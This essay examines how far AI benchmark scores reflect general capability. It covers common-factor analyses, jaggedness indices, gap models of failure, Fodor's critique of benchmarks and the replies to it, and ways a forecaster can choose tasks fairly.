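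Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which dates from around Gemini 3's release in late 2025, gives a lower figure of about half. Epoch used a wider mix of benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores, which may explain the difference. The *ADELE technical blog* makes a similar point about older studies, one of which found three factors and another only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to tests that aren't diverse enough.

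Age differences among the models probably account for much of the common factor. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, even if the abilities are unrelated. Epoch warns that benchmarks whose results span many years will show higher correlations for this reason. A better test of a general ability would compare models released within a few months of each other.

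Epoch's second factor, which was borderline statistically significant, separates models by developer. Models score high on it if they do well at operating computers and completing office tasks but badly at video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, so Epoch named the factor "Claudiness".

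Epoch offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all the benchmarks, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in either case. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. It considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

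The two explanations differ on how much training on some tasks improves performance on others. If the contingent explanation is right, models will lag on tasks that nobody pays to improve.

A single ability scale works less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore uses four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Using four abilities predicts scores left out of the fit much better than using one. The paper estimates that the best models in August 2026 were above every group of human experts in science, but that their fluid intelligence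 was probably only between that of average people and that of experts.

These estimates are fragile. The data contain only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so the fit needed extra assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as other people at everything. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. However, the single scale fails regardless of these details.

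### Tasks that nobody measured

A correlation between benchmarks gives no information about tasks outside the set. In the invented example, the correlations among the 15 tractable and 5 slow benchmarks would be the same whether systems gained 5 points a year on the 80 unmeasured tasks, 25 points, or none.

Correlation can mislead even about tasks in the set, because it ignores how fast scores rise. If total gains after one, two and three years were 5, 10 and 15 points on a slow task and 25, 50 and 75 on a tractable one, the two would correlate perfectly, although one rose five times as fast as the other. So progress can be very uneven even when scores are highly correlated, which is easy to miss when someone cites a strong common factor as evidence that AI is improving at everything.

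Even when two indices agree, they may not be measuring one general ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design benchmarks in response to the models of the day. The ECI and METR's time horizons both sped up in 2024, but a shared flaw in how people measure AI could explain both.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, to see whether the results follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, which would bias a collection of unusual tests toward those benchmarks.

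### Time horizons outside software

METR's time horizons provide some evidence on whether domains differ mainly in level or in rate. In 2025, METR extended the measure beyond its own software tasks and reported similar exponential trends in the other domains, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* illustrates how much AI performance varied by task when the best systems could do software tasks of roughly an hour. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems scored a little over 40%, which suggests a 50% horizon of less than two minutes, at least thirty times shorter than in software. Yet systems could also find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

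As with research judgement, a gap like this is a fixed delay only if both domains have the same doubling time. If both doubled every seven months, METR's long-run rate, the delay would be nearly three years. If the slower domain's horizon instead doubled every fourteen months, the gap would grow from thirtyfold to 120-fold in 28 months. A forecaster who knows only the present levels can't tell which is happening.

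The similar trends METR found count against the simplest version of the selection argument, that AI hardly improves except on tasks researchers favour. But METR could include only domains that already had benchmarks and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. The rates of improvement may also have diverged since 2025, because Epoch found the later acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming.

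### Measuring jaggedness

If one number hides the differences between tasks, another might measure them. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose comparing a model with people on each task. If people average μ on a task with standard deviation σ, and the model scores x, then

z = (x − μ) / σ

Z-values beyond a limit, for example 3 in either direction, are cut off so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-values across tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin on every task has a J of zero, and so does one that always loses by the same margin.

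| Model | z on a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) | z on visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the difference between the z-values. The newer model improved at both tasks, but more at the visual puzzles, so its profile is smoother. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration of the method.

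The cut-off has an odd consequence. A system 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 30 above at another gets a J of zero, although most people would call it extremely jagged. The index also depends on which tasks are in it. Suppose a model has one z-value on all tractable tasks and another on all the rest, and a share s of the tasks are tractable. Then

J = (difference between the two z-values) × √(s(1 − s))

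If researchers include 15 tractable tasks in a list of 20 instead of 10, the square root falls from 0.50 to 0.43, and the model looks 13% smoother even though it hasn't changed. A fair list of tasks is therefore as important for J as it is for an average.

J also describes levels at one moment, so we have to compare successive models to see how it is changing. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) define jaggedness by the spread of gains, which is closer to a difference in speed, but their paper is purely theoretical.

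In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a profile of 18 capabilities, such as working memory. They compare an average score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of attempts, which predicts little unless one also knows how high the bars were. They rate how much of each capability a benchmark question demands and estimate the level of demand at which a system starts to fail. They then asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered in their work. Comparing a system's profile with the employees' answers gives a rough guide to where a company might try AI, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it a task requires.

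### Why the typical task is harder than the typical gap

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains mathematically why users may meet more failures than an average suggests. Gans places all tasks on a line and assumes that a model knows the right answers at random points along it, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For a task at x, between known points a and b, the model has to guess from its neighbours. Its expected squared error is

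(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

which is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them.

The average gap between known points is 1/λ. But a random task is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, so the average task sits in a gap of 2/λ. Gans compares this to a bridge that alternates spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. An evaluation that weights every gap equally would measure half the error that users experience.

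Doubling the number of known points halves the expected error, but a task still falls, on average, in a gap between known points that is twice as long as the average gap. Gans uses this to explain how surprising failures can persist while benchmark scores improve.

That is true only in a relative sense. In Gans's model, the share of tasks in gaps longer than a fixed length L is (1 + λL)e^(−λL), where λ is the density of known points. If L is the original average gap, the share starts at 74%, falls to 41% when the number of known points doubles, and falls to 9% when it doubles again. A user with a fixed tolerance for error would see failures become rare. The model also assumes that developers add knowledge at random, but they choose where to add it. Their choices could close the longest gaps first or leave unmeasured tasks as thinly covered as before.

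### Fodor's argument and the reply to it

In *Line Goes Up?* (2025), James Fodor of the University of Melbourne goes beyond these measurement problems and argues, for three reasons, that benchmark scores don't reliably indicate general ability.

Developers tune their models to benchmarks, so the scores stop being good measures of general ability. Coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes the test worse at predicting their performance on other tasks. Developers can coach a model much more thoroughly than anyone can coach a person. GPT-4 scored 65% on a set of public physics questions and 26% on new versions generated by a program.

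Few benchmark designers have shown that scores on their benchmarks predict anything useful. They often assume that a task that requires intelligence in people must also require it in machines, although chess programs showed long ago that machines can do such tasks without it. On GPQA, human experts outscored non-experts by much more on the hard questions than on the easier ones, yet language models scored about the same on both. Fodor infers that the models answer differently from people, perhaps by using superficial cues.

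Models often fail when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter. Altering the names and numbers in simple arithmetic problems lowered scores by 1 to 9 percentage points, and adding an irrelevant fact lowered them by up to 65. Fodor concluded that models learn statistical shortcuts instead of the structure of a problem, and in February 2025 saw no reason to think the new reasoning models were different.

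Later evidence has weakened this last argument the most. Even in Fodor's own evidence, the irrelevant facts lowered the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17 points instead of 65. Models have since proved results that nobody had proved before, and a shortcut that only produces plausible answers would not get past a proof checker. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which companies are unlikely to have trained them on. It also reports that models write large programs from scratch nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. It is hard to explain reasoning that transfers to new games and rare languages as memorised test material.

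Epoch doesn't think this settles how far such abilities extend. In another of its tests, models play a long strategy board game repeatedly and have so far improved little or not at all from one game to the next. Epoch is also less certain about tasks that are hard to check.

Fodor's second argument is still sound. A model can reason well about new problems but do much worse at a job than its scores suggest, as OpenAI's internal data on delegated work appear to show. So the reply refutes the claim that benchmark gains are mostly illusory, but it doesn't show how large the gains are outside the benchmarks.

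### Checks for a forecaster

The most useful precaution is to choose the tasks before anyone knows how AI does on them. A random sample of 20 from the 100 invented tasks would show an average gain between 6 and 12 points almost every time, close to the true 9 and far from 20. Real forecasters could draw their sample from an existing list of work activities, such as the 232-entry list from the US Department of Labor that Morris and colleagues mention. Someone would then have to build a test for every activity drawn, including those expensive to grade, and publish all the results, including the zeros.

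Hidden tests, such as the protein contest, keep developers from training on the answers, but they don't correct for the choice of tasks. A hidden test of the 15 tractable and 5 slow tasks would still show a gain of 20 points.

Records of real use come closest to what most forecasters want to know. The Remote Labor Index uses projects from freelance websites, and people compare the AI's work with a human professional's. Epoch also mentions Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. One café isn't enough to establish a trend, but nobody selected its problems for being easy to grade.

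Like OpenAI's internal data, such records depend on which work people give to AI. Epoch's polling suggests that people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task. A forecaster should therefore ask what share of all the work went to AI, as well as how often the AI succeeded.
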